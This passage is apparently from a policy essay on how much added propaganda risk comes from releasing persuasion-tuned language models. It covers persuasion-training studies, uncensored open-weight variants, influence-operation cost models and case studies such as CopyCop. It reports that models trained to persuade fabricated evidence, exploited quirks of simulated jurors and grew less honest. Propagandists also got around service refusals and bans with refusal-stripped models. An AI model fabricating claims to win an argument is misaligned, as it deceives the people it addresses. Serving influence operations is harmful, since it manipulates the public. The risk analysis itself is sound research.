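In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a simulated juror, who initially put the chance of guilt at 10 per cent. Before training, the 4B model raised this by 49 percentage points and the 8B model by 37. After training, both raised it by 86, close to the maximum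 of 90.

The models also became much less honest. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could identify claims that had no basis in it, and these rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also made more fabricated claims in two settings they had not been trained on, selling houses and nutrition. They became worse at recognising their own fabrications, which suggests that some were errors rather than deliberate lies.

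Penalising deceptive and coercive tactics during training cut their use by more than half, but it also limited the improvement in persuasion to about a quarter, compared with three-quarters or more without the penalty. The best compromise combined penalties with explicit guidance and examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model. Training the models to detect fabrications did not stop them from fabricating.

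*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a tuned Qwen3-4B on 120 simulated people in situations such as medical and financial advice. The tuned model won full agreement in 52.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25.8 per cent for the best untuned model. The untuned models included the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Outright refusals were about equally rare for every model, and the tuned model did better mainly because fewer of its conversations ended without a decision.

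The training method made a large difference at the same size. Another version of the 4B model, trained with feedback only on the conversation as a whole, won agreement in 35.8 per cent of cases. A weak result from one tuning method, including SFT in the human trials, is therefore a poor guide to what a better method could achieve.

These gains are far larger than any in the human trials, but they probably overstate the effect on people, because a model that practises thousands of times on a simulated reader can learn that reader's quirks. The prosecutors trained by Wei and colleagues wrote phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which seems better suited to a program that reports a probability after every turn than to a human juror. Fabrication was also among the tactics most closely associated with success against the simulated juror, whereas the British study found no sign that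 false claims were especially persuasive to people.

The simulations are more informative about how training changes the models' behaviour, because the fabricated claims are in the text no matter who reads it. They show that rewarding a small model only for changing minds can make it far less truthful than the public model it came from. Hackenburg and colleagues found that re-ranking reduced accuracy only slightly, perhaps because their reward model could only choose among drafts that an unchanged model had written.

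### The missing comparison

Evidence from human participants is scarcer for tuned generators than for commercial models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combines seven studies, all of which used general-purpose versions of GPT-3, GPT-4 or Claude 3. The studies measured persuasion in different ways, from attitude change to ratings of how effective a message seemed.

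A direct test would randomly assign people to either the public chat model as its developer released it or the same model after persuasive tuning. Both models would need the same topics and the best available instructions. Testing short texts as well as conversations would help show why the results for SFT differ between the two human trials. Surveying participants again after a month would show whether any advantage lasts, and checking the models' claims would show changes in accuracy, which opinion scores don't measure.

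The test should also include versions trained with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The French trial was too small to settle whether preference optimisation helps, and the gains from reinforcement learning in the two October studies were measured only on simulated readers.

Another group could talk to the public model with its replies re-ranked by a reward model small enough to download. If re-ranking recovered most of the three points that the British team obtained with GPT-4o, releasing the reward model could be more dangerous than releasing a fine-tuned generator, because anyone could use it to make any public model more persuasive.

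## Would propagandists have an equal tool anyway?

Most propagandists could already download a model that rarely refuses and tell it to argue like a partisan. If tuning made a model much more persuasive, they would find that gain much harder to match. Counterfactual availability, the chance that a propagandist would have an equally useful tool without the release, therefore depends on what the tuning improved and who the propagandist is. The main substitutes are prompting the public model, downloading a version with its refusals removed, tuning one's own model, and using a closed service at the risk of a ban.

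### Prompting a small model

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested how well small models can play political characters on instructions alone. He wrote eight personas, each with an ideology between far left and far right, a style, a tone and an instruction such as "disagree". Three open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters and Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser, each played all eight. For each persona, each model wrote two replies for each of 180 posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One reply answered the original post and the other answered the comment that the poster had judged most convincing. Qwen3-30B, one of the four models, then scored all 11,520 replies. The whole process ran on a powerful laptop.

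The models stayed in character and never refused. Persona fidelity, the average of three scores from 1 to 5 for style, tone and political stance, was between 3.9 and 4.4 for every model. The personas became more partisan when answering a counter-argument. Depending on the model, the judge rated 42 to 64 per cent of the far-left and far-right personas' messages as extreme in direct replies to a post, and 69 to 85 per cent in replies to a counter-argument.

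Differences between the models explained at most about 5 per cent of the variation in fidelity and ideology, so Olejnik concluded that the design of the persona matters more than the choice of model. In *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, Olejnik writes that an operator can either tune a model or prompt it well, and advises against fine-tuning.

Olejnik's experiment can't support that advice on its own, because it compared only general-purpose models and included no tuned one. Their similarity is weak evidence of what persuasion training would add to any of them, and the same article lists such training among the strongest ways to increase persuasion. The experiment also had no human readers, and with only eight personas per model it could easily have missed real differences between models. Reply length was imperfectly controlled too, since he asked for about 300 characters but at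 most a quarter of any model's direct replies came within 20 per cent of that.

Still, the study is good evidence that an operator who wants a consistent partisan voice on ordinary political topics can get one without tuning a model. If a tuned generator offers only that, releasing it adds little misuse risk.

### Ready-made variants and home tuning

Operators can download versions of public models that other people have already altered to answer requests the originals refuse. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 original models with refusals removed that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Compressed copies, merged models and related datasets brought the total to 12,360 repositories. At least 1,055 accounts had produced originals. About 41 per cent of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough for many laptops.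 Output rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338 after new software simplified the work in late 2025. People who can't run a model themselves can rent one, and one company charges 20 cents per million input tokens.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj gave unsafe requests, some of them for election disinformation, to open models and to variants modified to refuse less. On average, the unmodified models complied with 18.8 per cent of requests and the modified ones with 74.1 per cent. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. So a developer whose tuned generator differs from the public model mainly in refusing less can argue that equal tools are already plentiful.

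That argument doesn't apply to persuasiveness. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* distinguishes training that removes refusals, which is already common, from training that makes a model better at a particular dangerous task, which it describes as likely only from sophisticated actors. Persuasion tuning is the second kind, and even thousands of variants that never refuse may include none that is unusually persuasive.

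Some operators could probably do the persuasion tuning themselves, since basic supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a common skill. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models made this way account for 21 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than any other kind of derived model, although downloads reflect how much tuned models are used, not how many people can make them. Tuning small models is also cheap. One 2023 estimate put the cost of bringing an open model up to the level of GPT-3.5 at under $600, and prices have been falling. Tuning the largest open-weight models takes more money and expertise, which Tse and colleagues expect will keep the risk from these models mostly with well-resourced actors.

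But SFT added little or nothing in the large British experiment. To copy the more successful re-ranking, an operator would need data on what changes people's minds, which is harder to get than computing time. So propagandists could most easily replace the cheap, common forms of tuning, but they would have few substitutes for a release that included the results of a large persuasion experiment.

### The price of each option

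In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) models what these choices cost a propagandist who needs many short social media posts. People can write all the posts, or a language model can draft them for people to review. The propagandist can run the language model independently or use a closed service that monitors for misuse.

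| Symbol | Meaning | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| w | hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | posts a person writes per hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | how many times faster reviewing is than writing | 2 to 10 |
| IC | cost of generating one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | share of drafts that are usable | varies by scenario |
| λ | chance that the service detects misuse, per draft | varies by scenario |
| P | cost of each detection to the operation | 0.5 to 2 hours' wages |
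| FC | fixed cost of obtaining one's own model | varies by scenario |

The wages and writing speeds come mostly from reporting on Russian "troll farms", and the reviewing speeds from studies of programmers who use AI. For n usable posts, the three costs are

people only = n × w/L

monitored service = (n/p) × (w/(αL) + IC + λP)

self-run model = (n/p) × (w/(αL) + IC) + FC.

Dividing by p accounts for the drafts that reviewers throw away. The monitored service has no fixed cost, but every draft carries some risk of a ban. The self-run model has a fixed cost but avoids that risk.

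Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with random values from these ranges. On average, a language model becomes cheaper than human writers once 25 per cent of its drafts are usable, with a 95 per cent interval of 12 to 51 per cent. If 75 per cent are usable, an operation that posts 10 million messages saves about $3 million, with a 95 per cent interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Monitoring can deter an operation whose only alternative is human writers, but the service would have to detect misuse in about 4 per cent of drafts. An open model that is nearly as good makes monitoring much less effective, because the operation will switch once bans cost it more than the open model's lower quality would. Musser estimates that monitoring could cost a 10-million-post campaign at most $740,000 if the service produces usable drafts 75 per cent of the time and the open model 70 per cent. That looks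 too high, because putting those rates into the paper's equations gives only about $100,000. The lower figure fits better with another result in the paper, which is less than $250,000 when the open model performs 90 per cent as well as the service.

Tuning an open model pays off quickly. If a model tuned for $600 produces usable drafts 85 per cent of the time, it becomes cheaper than an equally good service after about 130,000 posts, assuming the service detects misuse in 1 draft in 1,000. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million so that every draft is usable would be cheaper than tuning only above about 410 million posts. Even governments that run many campaigns would rarely need that many.

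The same equations can be used to estimate what a release is worth to a propagandist. Musser's ranges imply that generating and reviewing a draft costs about 10 cents on average. If 70 per cent of the public model's drafts are usable and 85 per cent of the tuned generator's are, the tuned one saves about 2.5 cents per post. An operation with 10 million posts would save $250,000, but it could get the same saving by tuning a model itself for $600, so the release is worth only $600 to it. An operation with 1,000 posts would save only $25, so it would not pay $600 for tuning and would have the tool only because someone published it. With these figures, tuning becomes worth paying for at about 24,000 posts.

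This calculation treats text as either usable or unusable, so a more persuasive post has no extra value. It also leaves out the cost of fake accounts, which can exceed the cost of writing. The $600 fixed cost covers only computing, and a beginner would also have to learn how to tune a model or find someone to help.

### From state services to hobbyists

Because of those fixed costs, the effect of the same release can vary widely between operators. The table below uses invented numbers. As before, g is the extra harm an operator would do with the tuned generator, measured here over a year, and c is counterfactual availability, so release adds (1 − c) × g.

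| Operator | g | c | Harm added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| State service | 50 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Commercial firm | 20 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Small group | 5 | 0.40 | 3 |
| One hobbyist | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

The state service is by far the most dangerous operator but accounts for little of the harm the release adds. The hobbyist can do only a fiftieth as much harm, but nine-tenths of that harm depends on the release. Fifty hobbyists would add 45 units of harm, far more than the other three operators together.

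A high value of c for state services seems reasonable. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wrote status reports claiming 300 operators in one province and experiments with locally run open-weight models. After ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI could not verify all the user's claims, but an organisation of the claimed size could hire someone to tune a small model.

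Commercial firms can also spread the cost of tuning a model over many clients, and bans may not stop them. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that an operation apparently run by a Russian marketing company had returned a year after OpenAI first exposed it and was combining ChatGPT with other companies' tools.

It is harder to judge whether small groups and hobbyists would have an equal tool anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. Yet 61 per cent of the producers that 10a Labs identified had published only one altered model, which suggests that many are occasional hobbyists. Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan without a state's resources, but he was a machine learning researcher. These people differ more in skill than in budget, so an assessor who gives every individual the same low c will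 overstate what some of them gain.

Language can matter as much as resources. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model for many languages, discusses the risk that a moderately skilled user would write disinformation in a language that other models handle badly. The developers judged the risk sufficiently mitigated and wanted native speakers to still be able to use the model in their language. Even a well-funded operator might find no equal substitute to download for a tuned generator in such a language.

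In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) imagine malicious actors ranked by how much each would gain from misuse after subtracting its costs. Cheaper tuning raises everyone's net gain, so misuse becomes worthwhile for those who had been just short of break-even. Releasing a propaganda-tuned model has the same effect. State services were already well past break-even, so the added harm depends on how many people were just short of it. Chan and colleagues use chemical weapons as their example, and they acknowledge that cheaper tuning also helps defenders.

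### Could they, and would they?

An operator who could build an equal tool may never do so. Musser asks whether propagandists look for the best method or settle for one that works. Analysts predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes, but fake videos and images remained a minor part of Russian operations for years, and synthetic images became common only when the software became easy to use. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, apparently because nobody had read the output before posting it. Organisations can also have reasons to avoid cheaper methods, as when a department's budget depends on its headcount and it would gain nothing by replacing its writers.

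Recent operators have differed in whether they run their own models. The Russian network CopyCop runs uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own machines, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a private Chinese company, apparently working for provincial governments, that used ChatGPT through VPNs even though capable Chinese models were free to download. OpenAI could not say why. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, Schneier (2025) predicted that such operators would run their models locally within a year, but Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported new cases of ChatGPT use in October 2026. OpenAI sees only the operators who use its service, so these cases show that some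 operators tolerate monitoring but not how many do.

If operators often fail to build what they could, c is lower than their abilities suggest, and release looks more dangerous. But an operator who can't be bothered to tune a model may not bother to download a tuned one either. Let a be the chance that someone without an equal tool would adopt the released model. The harm added is then

a × (1 − c) × g.

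Suppose two firms each have a 20 per cent chance of making an equal tool. The first wants one but lacks the skill, and would have an 80 per cent chance of adopting a published model. The second is content with its human writers and would have a 10 per cent chance of adopting one. Release adds 0.64g for the first firm and 0.08g for the second. Asking only whether a firm could build the tool would miss this difference.

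Adoption seems to depend heavily on convenience. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the surge in new models and coincided with easier ways to install them. A propaganda-tuned model that runs on a laptop without setup is therefore likely to reach more people who would misuse it than the same weights would if only an engineer could run them.

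### How long the advantage would last

"They would have it anyway" also leaves open when they would have it. If an equal tool would appear six months later, release causes six months of added harm. With g now measured per month, and T the number of months until the misuser would have an equal tool,

added harm = g × T.

Suppose releasing the tuned generator allows 2 extra units of harm a month. If propagandists would otherwise have had an equal tool six months later, the release adds 12 units. An assessor who ignored the harm because an equal tool would appear later would count 0, and one who assumed that nobody else would ever build one would count 120 over five years. Since nobody knows when an equal tool will appear, the assessor needs to use the expected delay. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that one will appear, the average wait is about ten months.

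The delay also differs between operators. A state service might need a few weeks to tune its own model, while a hobbyist has to wait until somebody else publishes one. OpenGPT-2 appeared six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, so anyone who could not have built it had to wait that long. The advantage ends once a new public model catches up. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes in its November update that the gap has been shrinking.

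The harm from a head start depends on when it falls, which an average can hide. Six months that include a close election could help an operator far more than six quiet months, so a developer may avoid much of the added harm by publishing after the vote. Some effects would also outlast the head start. For example, an operator who used the time to build up accounts with real followers would still have those accounts when everyone else got the same model.

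## Does better text make influence operations more harmful?

Most influence operations that companies and researchers have exposed reached few people. Those that reached many usually did so through accounts with large followings or through established news outlets, so more persuasive text would often have added little. It would add more where an operation already has an audience or where better writing helps it win one.

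### From text to behaviour

An operation has to produce text, distribute it, get people to see it, get them to believe it, and thereby change how they behave. As a rough model,

expected harm = n × d × v × s × b,

where n is the number of items the operation produces, d is the share it manages to publish and keep online, v is the average number of people who see each of those items, s is the average shift in their opinion, and b is the harm that each point of shift in one person does.

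Persuasion tuning is meant to increase how far a text shifts its readers' opinions. Suppose an operation keeps 1,000 posts online, each with 50 readers, and the public model's text shifts opinion by 3 points while the tuned model's shifts it by 4. Switching to the tuned model increases the harm by a third. An operation with 5,000 readers per post would also do a third more harm, but its total is a hundred times larger, so switching adds a hundred times as much harm.

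Researchers fix v in laboratory experiments by paying people to read a text or talk to a model, but real operations have to compete for attention. The steps also affect one another. Readers may share a well-written article more often, which raises v, while a large number of posts can lead a platform to delete the accounts that posted them, which lowers d. The quantity b is the hardest to estimate, because someone who agrees a little more with a statement may still vote as before.

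### Distribution as the bottleneck

In May 2024 OpenAI exposed several operations that had mixed AI-generated text with human writing. Ben Nimmo, one of its investigators, said that AI helped the operations produce more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. He told Michigan Public (2024) that an operation will struggle if it can't put its text in front of people in a credible way.

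OpenAI's February 2026 report describes something close to a natural experiment. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views.

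Follower counts therefore seem to explain much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. Because the comparison changes the account and keeps the writing roughly constant, it is good evidence that accounts matter but doesn't test whether the quality of the writing does too. That would require comparing better and worse tweets from the same account.

According to the same report, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement counted over 50,000 posts by the unit on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or less than 3 in 1,000, drew more than 300 shares or comments. In the unit's campaign against Sanae Takaichi, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular image on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, had 108. The user also recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. A more persuasive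 model could hardly have made the videos more effective, because almost nobody watched them.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) similarly found no evidence that a Chinese campaign playing on American worries about data centres and energy prices had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

If reach matters this much, the extra harm an operator could do with a tuned generator depends heavily on the size of their audience. Many operators with large audiences are states or well-funded firms, which could probably tune their own model. Hobbyists gain more from a release but seldom have a large audience. Both points lower the estimated marginal risk. A developer should worry more about someone with a large following, a political motive and no technical skill, such as a partisan influencer, because that person already has the audience but would otherwise lack the tool.

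### Volume, languages and conversation

Others think AI is easing the bottleneck. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, said in August 2025 that operators could now develop and deliver influence campaigns with unprecedented efficiency, speed and scale. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported his remark alongside leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that appears to use generative AI to build operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The remark and the documents are evidence of capacity, but they don't show that the resulting material changed anyone's mind.

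Volume can still help an operation with few followers, because each post has a small chance of spreading widely. If 3 posts in 1,000 take off, an operation that writes 100 posts can expect none to take off, and one that writes 10,000 can expect about 30. However, public models already make posts cheap to write, and the operator still needs accounts to post them from. The effect of volume is therefore a strong argument that AI in general makes propaganda more dangerous, but a weak argument that a tuned generator adds much to that danger.

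Chatbots offer another way to reach people who don't follow any of an operation's accounts. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) notes that language models sometimes answer questions with links to websites that belong to foreign information operations. To reach readers this way, an operator has to publish pages that chatbots will use as sources. The number of pages and their apparent reliability probably matter more for this than how moving the prose is.

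Fluency in foreign languages is a clearer benefit. In the year to September 2025, the Russian network CopyCop began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which Recorded Future had never seen it use. Staff of another Russian operation, which promoted a supposed think tank in Israel called the International Burke Institute, told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. But they did not use ChatGPT for the institute's website, where an article on German politics called the governing "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) treats the phrase as a probable machine translation. A tuned generator would add fluency mainly in languages that public models handle badly.

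Live conversation could matter more, since the laboratory studies found it more persuasive than a written message, at least at first, but it requires a person who is willing to talk. The best example in OpenAI's reports is a fraud, not a political campaign. Scammers who were very likely based in Cambodia bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram. There, the scammers used both automated replies and human staff with ChatGPT to get payments from them. Judging by what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, they may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

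If those figures are right, semi-automated conversation changed many people's behaviour, and advertising supplied the audience. A political operation with a budget could try the same approach. It would then have both an audience and a reason to want a model that argues better, and persuasion tuning would add the most harm when both are present.

### What the exposed operations did with AI

OpenAI rates the operations it exposes on the Breakout Scale, a measure from the Brookings Institution that runs from 1 (lowest impact) to 6. Operations in category 3 have spread among several communities on several platforms, and those in category 4 have reached mainstream media. The table covers six operations from 2026, two of which were reported in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October.

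| Operation | Main uses of ChatGPT | Observed reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia, aimed at Latin America) | Reports to superiors; some forged documents and audio scripts | Fact-checks, official denials, a reaction from a European politician | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Polishing articles, pitching them to editors, writing comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; little response to comments | 4 |
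| No Bell (Russia, aimed at Africa) | Articles and social media posts | 53 articles under one fake expert's name; few followers | Low 4 |
| Trolling Stone (defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina) | Articles and batches of comments | Some regional news sites; single-digit reactions to typical posts | Low 4 |
| Fish Food (Rybar) | Posts and batches of comments | Up to 150,000 views for one tweet | High 3 |
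| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |

All four operations rated 4 or above got material into news outlets. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI also compared the campaigns in the October accounts' internal reports and found that those that planted stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. These six may be unusual, since Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above a rating of 1 or 2.

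The Dark Clark operation is named after Mia Clark, the fictitious head of a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center. Its Russian operators recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know who they were working for and who seem to have produced most of the center's original material. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write up its work for its managers, and generating fakes made up a minority of that use.

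The fakes nonetheless had the most visible effects. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the operators released an audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. Another clip appeared to show the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Official denials are evidence that a story spread far enough to worry officials, but they don't show how many people believed it.

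One episode seems to have reached the last step of the chain. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a nationalist leader, because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. But NPR also reports that the operators sometimes claimed credit for events they had not caused.

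Very little of this depended on persuasive argument. The schools acted because they believed an education authority had asked them to, and the water clip was alarming because the speaker seemed to have inside knowledge. A model tuned to win political arguments would have helped little in either case, though one tuned to imitate official documents might have helped more. An assessor who tests only whether a model's text changes opinions could therefore miss a hazard.

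The Iranian operation offers better evidence that good writing can improve distribution. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the war between the US and Iran, and pitched the articles to editors. Antoniuk reports that the articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, and that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, but these attracted few likes, views or replies.

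Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the articles' language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. In the formula, this means better text raised d and v, in addition to any effect on s. His judgement is plausible, but nobody has compared these articles with unassisted ones. Some placements also didn't need an editor's approval. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can post.

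ChatGPT, a general-purpose service, was good enough to get these articles published. A tuned generator would make such an operation more harmful only if it got more articles past editors than ChatGPT could, or if the published articles persuaded more of their readers. Some operators manage without generated articles by copying genuine academic writing, which looks as credible as anything a model could produce. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the Burke Institute's website, 34 were copies of work that had appeared elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author.

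### CopyCop and its private models

CopyCop, which researchers also call Storm-1516, is the best-documented influence operation that runs its own models. Recorded Future considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, operates its websites with support from Russian military intelligence. The network created more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets.

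The AI-generated articles on CopyCop's sites are mainly rewritten news from real outlets. They make a site look established until the network uses it for a more damaging story, such as a forged document or a fake interview with a whistleblower, which sympathetic influencers then spread on social media. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or attracted mentions on social media, and the other 29 were still just republishing news. Recorded Future describes CopyCop's impact as significant because its targeted stories regularly get high engagement from real users, but it doesn't attribute that engagement to the quality of the rewritten news.

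The evidence about which models CopyCop uses is only suggestive. One article included a model's message giving January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, and Dougan had mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. Recorded Future matched these clues to two popular 8-billion-parameter variants of Llama 3. But models' stated cutoffs are often wrong, and the closest match it found had a cutoff of March 2023, so the identification is partly a guess based on popularity.

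At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and called for training models from a Russian perspective. He also said he had asked TASS, the state news agency, for articles to use in fine-tuning. At least one operator with an established distribution network therefore wanted a propaganda-tuned model and did not think the public models were good enough. This is evidence of demand, but it does not show that such a model would have made his sites more influential.

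In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (August 2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's websites, all from the year to 1 December 2025, and compared them with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the French press. They used a language model to search for instructions that the operators had accidentally published, and found them on 50 of the 84 sites and in 238 articles, or 9 per cent of the collection. Of these articles, 81 gave an invented identity for the model that wrote them, often an expert with more than 30 years of experience; 115 included the model's comments on its own work; and 42 contained stray English. The researchers did not check the results against human labels, so the counts are approximate.

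The most revealing leak was a ten-point checklist, left at the end of an article, of the instructions the model had followed. According to the checklist, it had rewritten a source article in French, removed references to other media, condemned Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky, and described Vladimir Putin favourably. The whole collection showed traces of similar instructions. Quoted sentences made up 11 per cent of the average propaganda article and 32 per cent of the average press article, and the propaganda was vaguer, more opinionated and more negative. About 10 per cent of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 per cent in the press. The two collections also differ in who wrote them and why, so the use of a model may not explain all these differences, but the match with the leaked checklist makes it more likely that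 the instructions caused some of them.

So the political slant in that article came at least partly from a prompt. None of the three Llama models that Recorded Future suspected was known to have been trained for persuasion. One was Meta's ordinary chat model, and the other two were variants with their refusals removed. The operation also published the model's notes along with its text, so the quality of its writing doesn't seem to be what limits it. Tuning could still help, because a model that wrote slanted news by default would need fewer instructions and might reproduce fewer of them in the articles. That would make the sites look more credible and the network harder to expose.

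Icard and colleagues also tried to identify which models had written the articles. Their method relies on the fact that language models tend to change machine-written text less than human text when rewriting it. All three suspected Llama models changed the propaganda less than the press articles, but so did Mistral and a model derived from it, and Mistral showed the largest difference. Of the two other models tested, one showed the opposite pattern and the other showed no significant difference. The result fits Recorded Future's account, but it is better evidence that a language model wrote the articles than that any particular model did. Neither investigation measured the articles' effect on readers.

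### Evidence about readers

*How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?*, by researchers at Stanford and Georgetown, describes a preregistered survey experiment that compared the effects on Americans of articles by real foreign propagandists and articles by GPT-3. The experiment measured respondents' agreement with the claim that each piece of propaganda was meant to support. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive. They became more persuasive when a fluent English speaker improved the prompt, selected the best outputs or did both, and under some conditions they matched the original propaganda.

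This is much better evidence on s than credibility ratings are, and it compares the model with material that operations had used. But the researchers supplied the audience, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have come across either kind of article. It also didn't include a tuned model. Tuning might replace some of the human editing, but the results suggest that an operator with a fluent editor could get much of the benefit from a general model as old as GPT-3.

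Evidence of an effect outside experiments is still missing. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, reviews recent operations. She describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used it to produce articles. DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

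An account log or a leaked prompt is enough to show that an operation used a language model, but measuring the effect requires knowing who saw its messages and what they would have thought otherwise. A platform could compare users who saw a campaign's posts with similar users who didn't, but people who follow partisan accounts may already have agreed with them. The views, shares, placements and denials in OpenAI's reports measure how far material travelled. They set a rough limit on how many people it could have influenced, but can't show whether it influenced anyone.

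### What threat reports miss

AI companies can examine only what happens on their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions an operation that used Anthropic's models and turned out to involve the same actor as an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Investigators could connect the two because both companies published reports. When an operator runs a model on its own computer, nobody receives account logs that could be used in this way.

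Counts of known cases can badly understate the use of private models. Suppose 60 operations use ChatGPT and 40 run their own models. If OpenAI catches 30 of its users and outside researchers identify the model behind only 4 of the others, private models account for 12 per cent of known cases but 40 per cent of operations. Propaganda-tuned models may be even harder to find. Researchers learned about CopyCop's models partly through obvious mistakes and partly because Dougan discussed them publicly. A careful operator with a better model would leave fewer clues, so the lack of documented campaigns using a persuasion-tuned model is only weak evidence that there are none.

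Internal reports have the opposite bias, because operators want to impress their managers. OpenAI could match some of the Chinese user's claims to posts online, such as the use of a rare hashtag, but other claims concerned private messages or events that left no public trace. Figures that make an operation look weak are probably more reliable, because operators have little reason to understate how many of their posts succeeded.

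Outsiders can check a campaign's reach more easily than its tools. A campaign that wins millions of readers has to publish its material openly, and researchers can often count views and trace copies without knowing which model wrote the text. They are therefore more likely to overlook a tuned generator than a very large public campaign. The main exception is private conversation, because a model used to argue with people one at a time in direct messages leaves no public record of how many people it reached or what the messages contained.

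## How to estimate the added risk before publication

Before anyone has misused a tuned generator, its developer has to decide whether to publish it. Records of past operations help estimate some factors, such as how many people an operator is likely to reach. For the rest, the developer needs a randomised trial that compares the tuned model's effect on people with that of a well-instructed public model, and a calculation that converts the difference into added influence.

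Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step framework adapted from threat modelling in computer security: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, gather evidence of marginal risk, judge how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They used it to grade seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One was Musser's cost analysis of influence operations, which in their view left out existing defences and evidence of marginal risk. An incomplete study can still be right about what it covers, but it can't establish on its own that a release adds risk.

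### Threat, existing risk and existing defences

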